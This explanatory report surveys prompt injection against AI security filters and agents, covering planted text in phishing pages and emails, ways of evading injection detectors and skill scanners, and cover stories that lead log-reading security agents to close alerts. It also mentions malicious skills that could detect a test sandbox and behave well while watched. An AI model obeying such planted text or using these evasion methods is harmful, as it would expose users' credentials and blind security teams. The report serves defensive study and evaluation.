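The most effective planted text falsely claimed that the page belonged to a research, teaching or training project. With the minimal prompt, such claims succeeded 58.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 97.3% on Grok 4 Fast. Their effectiveness may be why GPT-5 did much worse here than the older GPT-4o did against instructions in emails.

Koide and colleagues counted refusals and unreadable answers as successful attacks, so a filter that blocks pages in those cases would let through fewer pages than the table implies.

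InjectDefuser labels everything from the page as untrusted and tells the model to ignore any instructions or innocent explanations found there, such as a claim that the page is a training exercise. It can also look up the genuine web addresses of the brand the page appears to represent, such as Microsoft, which gives the model evidence that the page can't alter. Finally, it checks that the model's answer has the expected format. The defence worked very well with GPT-5 and poorly with Llama 4. With Gemma 3 it greatly increased false alarms, so part of that model's apparent resistance to attack came from calling more pages phishing.

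The team repeated the experiment on 25 real phishing sites, planting text in copies of the pages. GPT-5 missed 52.0% with the minimal prompt and 8.9% with InjectDefuser. This test used fewer kinds of planted text than the first but kept the most effective one, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean real sites are harder to judge. The GPT-5 version tested dates from August 2025, and several generations of models have followed it.

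### Phishing emails sent to real targets

In the summer of 2025, news outlets began reporting emails that contained text apparently meant for AI filters. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes a fake password-expiry notice whose source contained possible instructions to automated analysis tools. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a more explicit case, a fake Booking.com invoice sent in September 2025. It hid remarks in several languages and an instruction to language models to classify the email as benign.

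By 2026, attackers were also hiding text that gave no instructions. The email-security company Sublime Security found an Adidas newsletter in one phishing email and a romance novel in another, both in type too small to see. According to Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*, the company believes the newsletter was there to show a model a trusted brand. Luke Wescott, a threat detection engineer at Sublime, told IT Brew that the attackers were "seeing what they can get away with", which suggests they were experimenting more than using a proven method.

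Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails between April and July that combined offers of gift cards or expiring reward points with hidden stories and project notes. Barracuda, which sells email security, argues that the hidden text can shift a language model's assessment of an email, but it gives no failure rate for any filter. Barracuda detected all of these emails, so the count measures attempts at evasion rather than successes.

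Microsoft found an even larger campaign while looking for prompt injections. Its researchers had written a rule to find emails with a rare group of invisible characters, which attackers can use to hide instructions to AI assistants. On February 8, 2026, the rule matched about 21,000 emails. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and matches peaked later that month at 2.37 million. The sampled emails were offers of business loans and contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put the characters inside common finance words to stop filters from recognizing the offers.

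More than 99% of the campaign's messages triggered protections that didn't depend on spotting the characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation and the links. If that rate held on the busiest day, fewer than 24,000 messages would have depended on the new rule. Microsoft was measuring its own product. The figure also covers all of the product's layers together, so it doesn't show how a language model would have done alone.

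An email can also get past a filter for reasons unrelated to its hidden text. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another Barracuda case, in which a message from a public-sector domain passed sender-reputation checks. Its hidden instructions targeted the assistant that summarizes the recipient's inbox, not the filter. These cases establish that attackers are trying to influence AI systems through email, but the published figures don't show that such attempts have caused a language-model filter to fail.

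### A small detector in front of a large model

A prompt-injection detector is usually a small classifier that checks each text sent to an application and either blocks it or passes it unchanged to a larger language model. Developers keep the classifier small because it has to check every text quickly and with little computation. Meta's original Prompt Guard had 86 million parameters, while large language models have billions.

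The larger model was trained on far more text than the classifier, including misspellings, unusual alphabets and encoded messages, so it can interpret some altered instructions that the classifier hasn't learned to recognize. The classifier has to label even text it can't interpret. If it labels that text "benign", the gate forwards the original to the larger model, which can recover its meaning.

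*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) gave an early measurement of this problem. The team, from the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, tested six detectors placed in front of GPT-4o-mini. They altered 476 prompt injections in two ways, by changing characters and by replacing or misspelling the words that most influenced the detector. The table gives average attack success rates for only five of the detectors, because the sixth, from Nvidia, handles only jailbreaks and was not in the prompt-injection test.

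| Detector | Altered characters | Altered words |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 88.0% | 14.8% |
| ProtectAI, version 1 | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shield | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70.4% | 2.8% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 20.3% | 67.9% |

One kind of character change evaded every detector every time. The averages also hide that Meta's detector nearly always withstood altered words but usually failed on altered characters, while the second version of ProtectAI's detector had the opposite weakness. A buyer who tested only one kind of change could therefore have ranked either detector above the other.

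The researchers could see a confidence score after each change when they attacked detectors that anyone can download, but Microsoft's hosted service returned only a label. They used the second version of ProtectAI's detector to estimate which words mattered, then changed those words in attacks on Microsoft's service. This raised the success rates of seven of their eight word-based methods by up to ten percentage points. Keeping a detector's scores private gives limited protection when a similar detector is public.

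Hackett and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector classified the altered text as benign. Their success rates therefore don't measure whether the detector would have caught the original text, or whether the larger model would have followed the altered version. The researchers notified the vendors between February 2024 and April 2025, and at least one of them, Meta, has since released a new version of its detector.

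### Later tests of detectors

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors, four of them ready-made, on attacks and on harmless text that resembles them. The altered attacks in the table are 405 examples with changed characters, and the harmless texts are 1,472 passages about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour.

| Detector | Recall, ordinary attacks | Recall, altered attacks | Harmless texts flagged |
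|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 85.8% | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% |
| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 32.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42.0% | 48.4% | 18.0% |

Changing characters made little difference to these detectors. The second version of ProtectAI's detector had also withstood most character changes in the earlier experiment. But Shire and Kim ran a fixed test with only three families of character changes, so any of these detectors might still fail under an adaptive attack.

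Prompt Guard 2 missed most attacks even when they were not disguised, partly because it is designed to detect explicit attempts to override instructions. These make up only 29% of the attacks in the benchmark's main collection, and many of the others rely on role-play or a false context. An attacker might therefore evade the detector without disguising anything, by choosing a type of attack outside its scope.

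Subject matter can have a similar effect. Shire and Kim trained three detectors. One of them, based on the small language model DistilBERT, caught nearly every attack that used medical or financial vocabulary but only 43.5% of those that used programming vocabulary. A security product that inspects code would have to process this kind of text.

A guard model, which screens requests for another language model, can appear to cope with altered text because it flags more requests overall. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of harmful requests in the unaltered part of the test and only 16% in the altered part, but its false-positive rate rose from 7% to 24%. Nvidia's Nemotron guard did worse on altered text by both measures, with its miss rate rising from 26% to 39% and its false-positive rate from 4% to 7%.

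### Misses and false alarms

Many detectors score each text and block those that score above a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the full range for the three detectors they had trained. They wanted an F1 score of at least 0.95 and false alarms on no more than 10% of harmless security-related texts from public collections. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real. No threshold met both targets, and their best detector still flagged at least 22.6% of the harmless texts.

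Moving the threshold failed because many of the errors were extreme. In one training run of the best detector, about a third of all the harmless texts scored 0.9 or higher, in the same range as real attacks. A simple list of keywords and patterns caught only 3.5% of ordinary attacks but flagged 22.9% of the harmless texts, so security vocabulary alone can cause false alarms. Shire and Kim chose these texts to be difficult, and ordinary traffic would produce far fewer errors, but a security team's own correspondence may closely resemble the test texts.

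How much false alarms matter depends on how common attacks are. Barracuda examined 3.1 billion emails from January 2026 and found that one in three was malicious, spam or otherwise unwanted, according to CMOtech UK's *AI fuels rise in phishing attacks, Barracuda finds* (2026). Phishing made up 48% of the malicious activity, so it was at most about 16% of all mail, because the unwanted third also includes spam. Hasan and colleagues used a phishing rate of 10% in their test of realistic conditions. If filters that need less compute remove most phishing first, the rate in the mail that reaches a language model could be closer to 1%.

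Suppose a mail filter opens one linked page from each of 10,000 emails, and every phishing page contains planted text. The table applies the rates that Koide and colleagues measured on real phishing and legitimate sites.

| Filter | Caught, of 1,000 phishing pages | False alarms, of 9,000 | Caught, of 100 phishing pages | False alarms, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, minimal prompt | 329 | 585 | 33 | 644 |
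| Gemma 3, InjectDefuser | 796 | 2,268 | 80 | 2,495 |
| GPT-5, minimal prompt | 480 | 144 | 48 | 158 |
| GPT-5, InjectDefuser | 911 | 108 | 91 | 119 |

When 10% of the pages are phishing, Gemma catches 467 more of them with the defence but raises 1,683 more false alarms, or fewer than four per extra catch. At 1%, it raises about 39 more false alarms per extra catch, and only 3% of its alerts are correct. For GPT-5, the defence reduces both missed phishing pages and false alarms in this example, but more than half of the model's alerts are still false when phishing is rare. The exact counts are uncertain because the rates behind them come from small samples of 25 phishing sites and 250 legitimate ones.

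Language also affects the false-alarm rate. Hasan and colleagues translated 170 harmless emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.4% of the English versions and, on average, 24.1% of the translations. GPT-4o's rate rose less, from 10.0% to 13.7%. A company that chose a threshold using English mail could therefore block a large share of legitimate messages from customers abroad.

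### Cleaning text before inspection

Text normalisation removes invisible characters and converts unusual ones to standard forms before the filter inspects a message. Microsoft recommends doing this before any search for suspicious words. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform the loan campaign used to send its emails, told Microsoft that its moderation system reached the same verdict on a message with or without the invisible characters.

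The characters are also useful evidence, so a filter should record them before removing them. Microsoft's first rule raised false alarms on emails with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which also contain these characters. Once the rule exempted the flags, most of the remaining matches before the campaign came from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers.

Software that removes hidden messages from text before a prompt-injection detector inspects it must also send the cleaned text to the larger model. Otherwise, the detector inspects harmless text while the larger model still receives the hidden instruction. Microsoft recommends the same cleaning for any text that goes to an AI assistant.

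Microsoft's email product can also take a picture of a message and extract the words a person would see. This removes most of the difference between the text in a message's source and the text a reader sees, but Koide and colleagues found that models with good vision could read faint text in screenshots that people would probably overlook. Better vision may help a model recognize a fake login page but also expose it to more planted text.

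Cleaning characters has no effect on a message rewritten in ordinary words. Sultana and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase each message before classification, which corrected the verdict on 16–25% of the spam that had passed after guided rewriting. Paraphrasing worked better against injected instructions on Llama, correcting 54% of the cases in one spam dataset and 89% in the other. They also used a model to check for signs of manipulation, which detected every injected instruction without a false alarm but missed at least 95% of the rewritten spam. A test for unnatural language missed at least 91% of the rewritten spam because those messages read like normal prose.

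### Retraining on attacked examples

Developers can add altered attacks to a detector's training data so that it learns to recognize them. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an experiment in which this raised the F1 score of a phishing classifier based on BERT, an older language model, from 86.2% to 91.7%. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the same families of character changes that they used in the test, and the detectors caught 97–99% of the altered attacks. This result is good evidence that retraining works against familiar changes, but it doesn't show whether retraining works against new ones.

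*WARD* (2026) trains a guard model for web-browsing AI agents on attacks that include text aimed at the guard itself. Under such attacks, this guard kept nearly all of its recall, while existing guard models lost much of theirs. The paper also reports strong resistance to adaptive attacks, including some from a separate benchmark.

Training a detector on harmless texts that resemble attacks can reduce false alarms, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of text. When Shire and Kim added such examples to their training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on test texts that people had written to the same guidelines. The false-alarm rate remained far above 10% on security-related texts from public collections, and adding more examples of the same kind didn't help. Shire and Kim did not try training on examples that resembled the public texts. A company retraining a detector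 could add its own harmless mail to the training data, provided it keeps some aside for testing.

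## Payloads in places the scanner does not read

Better training helps a detector only with text it receives. Most scanners skip some file types, folders and long passages to save money, and some harmful content doesn't exist until the software runs. Much of the recent evidence comes from agent skills, the installable folders of instructions and scripts that extend OpenClaw and other AI agents. In a 2026 experiment, researchers altered malicious skills to exploit these gaps, and the stronger of their two approaches evaded each of eight scanners more than 90% of the time. A tool that ran the skills and monitored their effects still caught most of them, but it missed attacks that did not run during the test.

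### Skill marketplaces and ClawHavoc

A skill's central file, SKILL.md, contains the skill's description and instructions. The agent loads the other files when it needs them. According to *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), the programming agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI support this format, and some marketplaces collect skills from public repositories without requiring a security review.

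Unit 42 points out that nothing isolates an installed skill from the agent's own authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in, without exploiting a software flaw.

Koi Security discovered the best-known campaign on February 1, 2026, and named it ClawHavoc, according to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub marketplace. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 341 were malicious, and that 335 of those used a fake prerequisite to install Atomic Stealer, which steals data from Macs. A later count, repeated in VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, links 1,184 skills to 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub.

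Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. Koi put the share at 12% of skills on ClawHub during the campaign. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), the security company Snyk counted only confirmed malicious payloads and found 76 in 3,984 skills from several marketplaces, about one per 52 skills. At least eight of the malicious skills were still available on ClawHub when Snyk published.

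Socket notes that several of the reported skills, such as the fake Yahoo Finance tool, contained no malware and only directed an agent or user to it. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes 37 skills, all from one account, with a payload on outside websites that ClawHub's scan could not reach.

### Why scanners leave things out

Developers limit what a scanner reads by length, file type and location, because examining everything would cost more and might be less accurate. OpenClaw runs its full set of scanners on thousands of newly published skills and updates every day, using millions of GPT-5.5 tokens. Cloudflare found that large inputs can make a model miss more.

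The security company Trail of Bits, in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), tested how much protection this leaves. Its researchers wrote four openly malicious skills and tried them on ClawHub's scanners, an open-source scanner from Cisco, and the three scanners used by the skills.sh marketplace. They needed less than an hour to devise and build three of the skills and a few hours for the fourth.

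ClawHub used two language-model scanners: Code Insight, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenClaw's own scanner, which ran on GPT-5.5. The researchers got a skill past both by padding its file, as in the npm package that ESET described. OpenClaw's scanner cut the file off before the harmful part. Code Insight also missed the harmful part, and the researchers thought its model had become confused.

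Another skill included a compiled file that did not match the source code beside it. Cisco's scanner reported no findings, and the skill passed the checks on skills.sh. Cisco's fixed rules did not cover the compiled file, and nothing directed its language model to inspect it. The scanner also ignored hidden files and concentrated on files that SKILL.md mentioned.

ClawHub avoids this problem by accepting only approved file types and rejecting compiled programs and archives. Trail of Bits found that this rule did not meaningfully restrict what skills can do, and contributed a similar strict mode to Cisco's scanner.

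The fourth skill put a harmful setting where the scanner could read it and presented it as routine company configuration. Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected the setting but rated it low risk and labelled the skill safe. Wider coverage would not have changed that result, because the model had already read the relevant lines.

Distrusting every explanation would create false alarms. Trail of Bits considered a script in Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office files about as suspicious as a skill could be, but the script probably has an innocent technical purpose. OpenClaw found a skill for which one scanner reported 173 findings, but OpenClaw's own scanner classified it as suspicious, not malicious.

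Trail of Bits showed that each scanner could fail, but four skills can't show how often scanners fail in practice. Real attacks provide some evidence. Between February and May 2026, after ClawHub had introduced scanning, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. One had an inflated file size that exceeded the scanners' limits. OpenClaw banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five is a small number for a marketplace of that size, but it includes only the skills that Unit 42 found.

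### Instructions hidden from reviewers

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) reported on 35,878 skills that people had submitted to the service, of which VirusTotal classified 6,637 (18.5%) as malicious. That share may not apply to marketplaces as a whole, because people may be more likely to submit skills they already suspect.

About 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code. The harmful part was an instruction in plain language, such as a request to send data to an outside address.

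In most of the malicious skills, anyone who opened the files could see the instruction or code, even if its author had made it look routine. VirusTotal found concealed instructions in only 90 skills, or 1.4% of the malicious ones.

| Place of the hidden instruction | Malicious skills |
|---|---|
| Below a long run of blank lines | 56 |
| In a comment that web pages do not display | 28 |
| In or among invisible characters | 6 |

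There were probably fewer than 90 separate attackers. Fourteen of the 28 skills with hidden comments ended with a comment that registered the agent with the same outside service. Some of the six skills with invisible characters were demonstrations with harmless payloads.

The count of 90 skills is a minimum, because VirusTotal counted a skill only if its own system had flagged the hidden instruction as malicious. The count excludes any skill whose instruction was hidden well enough to evade that system.

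A hidden comment conceals a payload only from people, because a model receives the raw file. Blank lines can also conceal it from a scanner that truncates the file. VirusTotal recommends that reviewers open the raw file and look at its end. It also recommends that scanners remove invisible characters and shorten runs of blank lines before analysis. Shortening the blank lines would help against truncation and require almost no extra processing.

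### Content that changes after the check

A scanner can examine a whole skill correctly and still approve it, only for the skill to become dangerous later. In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated this with a skill that looked harmless. The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and reportedly reached 26,000 agents, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026).

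The skill directed agents to a web address for further instructions. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that AIR replaced the content at that address after the skill had passed its checks. A more capable model would not have helped, because the replacement content did not exist when the scan ran. Hoppe traced the skill's submission and review on GitHub, which supports part of the account. The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR, which sells security products.

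TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers have also published clones of existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims could be much lower, since some people may have downloaded a copy before it became malicious, or downloaded it more than once.

ClawHub's daily rescans can catch a change inside a skill's package, but a change on an outside website does not alter the package. A scanner could follow the links, but it would receive only what the website sent at that moment.

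### Eight scanners against disguised skills

In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology measured how well scanners cope with an attacker who deliberately uses these gaps. They collected 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub and disguised them in two ways. The lighter disguise mainly changed how the harmful parts looked, and the stronger one kept them out of the scanner's view until the skill ran. The researchers surveyed nine scanners, all of which left some files or folders unread, and reported results for eight.

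Five of the eight scanners use no language model and work by matching patterns or analysing code structure. A sixth, Caterpillar, combines such rules with an optional language-model stage. Ji and colleagues tested these six on all 1,613 skills. The stronger disguise evaded each of them at least 96% of the time, and five of them more than 99.8% of the time. The lighter disguise succeeded more than 80% of the time against five and 67.7% of the time against the other.

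The remaining two scanners, Cisco's and Nova, combine rules with a language model. Because they cost more to run, the researchers tested them on a random sample of 100 skills. The stronger disguise evaded both more than 90% of the time (90.1% for Nova). The lighter disguise evaded Cisco's scanner 96% of the time but removed only 46% of Nova's findings.

The rates for these two scanners are less certain than the sample of 100 suggests, because the researchers calculated each rate only from skills that the scanner had flagged before they were disguised. In the test of the stronger disguise, Cisco's scanner produced 26 findings on the unaltered sample, so its rate is based on at most 26 skills. The results omit the ninth scanner, the only one that relied on a language model alone, so the experiment provides much stronger evidence about fixed rules than about language models.

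Ji and colleagues also let their simulated attacker read each scanner's rules and prompts and test altered skills against the scanner. This access is realistic only for scanners whose code is public, as it was for these. The researchers counted an evasion as successful if the scanner passed the skill and certain essential parts of the payload were still present.

The researchers tested whether the disguises broke skills by applying them to ordinary, useful skills and running a benchmark of 87 tasks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about as many tasks with the disguised skills as with the originals. This makes widespread damage to the 1,613 malicious skills unlikely, though it does not prove that all of them still worked.

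### Running the skill and judging its effects

Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate, a tool that runs a skill before anyone installs it and looks for actions such as reading a password and sending it somewhere. An attacker can disguise a file in many ways, but stealing a password still requires those actions.

Suppose a skill claims to format reports but also sends the user's private login key to an attacker. SkillDetonate runs an AI agent in a sandbox, where the agent follows the skill's instructions as a victim's agent would. The experiments used the open-source agent OpenCode with a DeepSeek model.

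When the skill tries to read the login key, the sandbox supplies a unique marker instead. No real key is present, so none can leak. The marker identifies which sensitive file the skill tried to read.

SkillDetonate then tracks where the data goes. If a program reads the marked file and writes a new one, the tool treats the new file as sensitive too. This works even if the program compresses or encrypts the data, because the tool records which program read and wrote each file and doesn't need to recognize the contents. The agent can also pass on information by reading a file and later writing a message. The agent has only seen the marker, so if the marker appears in the message, the information must have come from the sensitive file.

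Some skills write files containing new instructions while they run. SkillDetonate watches for these files and gives them to the agent to carry out, so the test also covers instructions that were not in the original package.

Finally, the tool bases its verdict on two rules, not on the agent's opinion of the skill. Marked data must not reach an outside address the operator has not approved. The skill must not write outside its permitted folders, or install or run programs from untrusted sources. In the example, the login key's marker reaches the attacker's address, so the tool judges the skill "malicious".

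The table compares SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with a plain agent, which used the same software and model but was asked only whether the skill was malicious. The benchmark attacks are artificial, while the real skills are malicious ones that other researchers collected.

| Test | Cisco's scanner | Plain agent | SkillDetonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attacks caught, unaltered | 64.0% | 55.3% | 98.0% |
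| Lighter disguise | 5.3% | 52.0% | 96.7% |
| Stronger disguise | 24.0% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| Another team's disguise | 84.7% | 38.0% | 89.3% |
| **Benchmark average** | 44.5% | 56.0% | 94.8% |
| Real malicious skills caught, unaltered | 98.6% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Lighter disguise | 10.1% | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| Stronger disguise | 9.6% | 56.6% | 90.5% |
| **Average for real skills** | 39.4% | 73.4% | 87.3% |
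| Harmless skills flagged, unaltered | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Lighter disguise | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Stronger disguise | 30% | 38% | 0% |
| **Average false alarms** | 11.3% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Time per skill | 21 seconds | 38 seconds | 153 seconds |

The paper's headline detection rate of 97% averages the first three rows. The 94.8% figure also includes the other team's disguise. Ji and colleagues did not have that disguise in mind when they designed the tool, so 94.8% is the better estimate of performance against new methods.

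Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of real, undisguised malicious skills, eleven percentage points more than SkillDetonate. A marketplace that replaced its ordinary scanner with SkillDetonate could therefore miss more undisguised attacks. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping ordinary scanners as a lightweight first filter, but not relying on them to decide whether a skill is safe.

On real skills, the lighter disguise lowered the plain agent's score by less than five points and that of Cisco's scanner by almost 90. This may be because a language model can recognize a harmful purpose even when the wording changes. But Ji and colleagues had tuned the lighter disguise to evade Cisco's scanner, and the plain agent might have done much worse against a disguise tuned to evade it.

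The stronger disguise made harmless skills look suspicious to both the plain agent and Cisco's scanner. SkillDetonate flagged none of those skills, because they did nothing forbidden when they ran. Its overall false-alarm rate was 2%, or three alarms in 150 tests of 50 harmless skills in three versions each. These skills came from the benchmark, so the rate could differ in a marketplace where many skills legitimately install software or contact outside services.

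If the rate held, the 67,453 skills in a dataset that OpenClaw published would produce about 1,350 false alarms. Testing the skills one at a time would take about 119 days. A marketplace could use many machines at once and would need to test each version only when it appeared, but testing would still cost much more than running Cisco's scanner.

Ji and colleagues removed parts of the tool to find out what each contributed. When the tool judged actions alone, without following the data, detection on the benchmark hardly changed, but false alarms rose from 2% to 16%. This happened because many legitimate programs read private files or use the network, and the tool could no longer detect whether private data was leaving. When they stopped the agent from carrying out newly created instructions, detection under the stronger disguise fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

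Companies have started to offer similar inspection. In August, Zenity (2026) announced a free service that runs skills in a contained environment, and said its researchers had found dozens of malicious skills that evaded ordinary scanners. Those findings show that the method works on some live attacks, but they don't measure how many the service misses.

### When the harmful path never runs

SkillDetonate can detect only what happens during the test. In most of the cases it missed among real skills, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out, so there was no effect to observe. An agent, unlike an ordinary program, may overlook an instruction, decide that a condition does not apply, or refuse.

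A more careful agent could therefore make the tool less accurate. If the model in the sandbox refuses to send a login key to a stranger, the skill appears harmless. A user whose agent runs on a more obedient model may then install the skill, and that agent may send the key. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special agent to carry out every instruction it finds, which would be safe only because the sandbox contains no real secrets. Without such an agent, a tool could at least report the instructions its agent refused to follow, rather than simply labeling the skill "safe" after an incomplete test.

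Other attacks failed in the sandbox because something they needed was missing. The attacker's server might have gone offline, or the skill might have required an account or access key that the researchers had not provided. A few skills exceeded the 15-minute time limit. More realistic sandboxes with imitation services could trigger some of these attacks, but building and maintaining them would take work.

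SkillDetonate's 87.6% detection rate on unaltered real skills leaves out some of the hardest cases. Of the 703 malicious skills in the original collection, Ji and colleagues kept the 622 whose harmful effects they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate missed all of the other 81, the rate would fall to about 78%.

An attacker can also make a skill behave well while it is being tested. Like other malware, the skill could check for signs of a sandbox, for example by asking the agent whether its surroundings look like a test. Ji and colleagues discuss this possibility but did not measure it. They propose running each skill several times with different prompts and environments. This would make the test harder to recognize, but it could not guarantee that every hidden action would occur during testing.

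Detecting an attack like AIR's would also require repeated sandbox runs. A sandbox that followed the link before AIR changed the page would have recorded only harmless behaviour, and its verdict would have been outdated once the new instructions appeared.

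## Manipulation of security agents that use tools

A deployed security agent works with real systems, unlike an agent in a sandbox, which can safely obey a malicious skill because the passwords there are fake. Depending on the product, a security agent can search logs, run an unpacker, open web pages, close alerts, comment on code or run commands, so an attacker who misleads it may gain more than a wrong verdict. Researchers have published only a few tests of this, mostly on prototypes rather than commercial products. In several, blunt orders to the model failed, but false explanations that fit the agent's task often worked.

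### One alert, step by step

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes the usual cycle for agents that repair faults in computer systems. An alert activates the agent, which requests logs and other data over several rounds. It then submits a diagnosis to a person, or to another agent that carries out the repair. Agents that investigate attacks work in much the same way. The alert might report, for example, that an employee's laptop has run an unfamiliar program and sent data to an address it had never contacted before.

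The agent adds the result of each request to the text that the model processes before choosing its next step. A false statement found early can therefore influence which evidence the agent looks for later. A scanner that assembles its prompt only once does not have this problem.

Text from outsiders can enter at almost every step.

| Step | Text an outsider may control |
|---|---|
| The agent opens the alert | The program's file path and command line |
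| It searches the logs | Requested web addresses, attempted usernames, the name a browser gives itself |
| It reads related tickets | Explanations and comments, if the attacker can submit tickets or has stolen an account |
| It opens a web page | The whole page |
| It unpacks the program | File names and text inside the program |
| It chooses a tool | The tool's description, if an outsider supplied the tool |

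Logs are the easiest of these to reach, because anyone who can send a request to a public server can usually get some text recorded. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud providers record the names of stored files and the details of requests exactly as the client sent them. Decoys, fake resources that defenders plant to catch intruders, add to the exposure because an intruder who can write to one can expect a defender to read the result.

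An attacker can sometimes get text to an agent without completing a connection. According to PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*, OpenClaw copied text from incoming requests into its logs before accepting the connection, and an AI agent might later read those logs when troubleshooting. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.13 by cleaning and shortening the text.

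Tools also create risk because they act on hostile material. ESET warns that attackers could hijack an agent's calls to unpackers and similar programs to deliver and run malware. Attacks through tool descriptions are less well studied, and none of the security-operations tests described below planted text in one.

In the laptop example, a misled agent could do three kinds of harm. It could close the alert and miss the theft. It could take a wrong action, such as disconnecting a healthy server or installing a dangerous "repair". It could also let the attacker misuse its access, for example by revealing a password. These harms can occur separately, since an agent may leak the password and then correctly report the theft.

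### Missed threats

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in simulated logs of attacks and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model had to label each log, summarize it or recommend a response. It had no tools and could not look for more evidence. Each test condition contained 120 malicious logs.

False claims of authority got some malicious logs labeled benign, and so did text that imitated the structure of the surrounding data to make it look as if a decision had already been made. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never did. The table gives the success rates of these two methods for labeling and summarizing. A summary counted as a successful attack if it left out the attack, followed the planted instruction or reached a false benign conclusion.

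| Defence | False authority, labels | Forged structure, labels | False authority, summaries | Forged structure, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% |
| Marking and a keyword filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% |
| Marking and fixed answer formats | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% |

The failed orders serve as a rough control because the model labeled no malicious log benign when the logs contained them. Its misses under the other attacks are therefore unlikely to be ordinary errors. Summaries were easier to corrupt than labels and harder to check. In the worst case, 96% of the summaries misled the reader, but none carried an explicit benign label, so software that looked for such a label would have detected none of them.

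The highest attack success rate for recommended responses was 39%. Averaged over all attacks and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answer formats. These results come from tests on one old model, in which attackers had a single attempt.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report a much higher average success rate, 83.4%. They tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. When they split the text across several entries, so that a filter examining one entry at a time would miss it, the rate was 76.4%. Combining input filters, a stricter prompt and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4%. The 83.4% covers attacks with four goals, including concealment, false alarms and leaked information, so it isn't the share of attacks that an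 analyst would miss.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested newer models in a simulated company with 200 employees and 35 log sources, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. Ordinary detection software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model then decided which alerts a person should see. Canale used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, and Gemini 4 with its reasoning set to low effort.

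The models missed many attacks even when no one tried to mislead them. They removed about 90% of the false alarms, but of the 39 attacks that the detection software had found, Flash-Lite removed every alert for 17 and Gemini 4 did so for 12. When Canale let Gemini 4 use tools to search for more evidence, it missed only 9, but it let through 9.3 false alarms a day instead of 3.3 and cost about 50% more to run.

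Canale then tried two kinds of planted text. Fixed, instruction-like strings changed Flash-Lite's decision in one case and Gemini 4's in none. In the adaptive test, an attacking model wrote a cover story for the attack, received only the verdict, and tried again if it failed. The successful stories contained no instructions and presented the activity as routine work, such as an authorized repair.

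| | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any cover story | 19 | 4 |
| Others closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Others closed after all attempts | 56% (eight attempts) | 17% (four attempts) |

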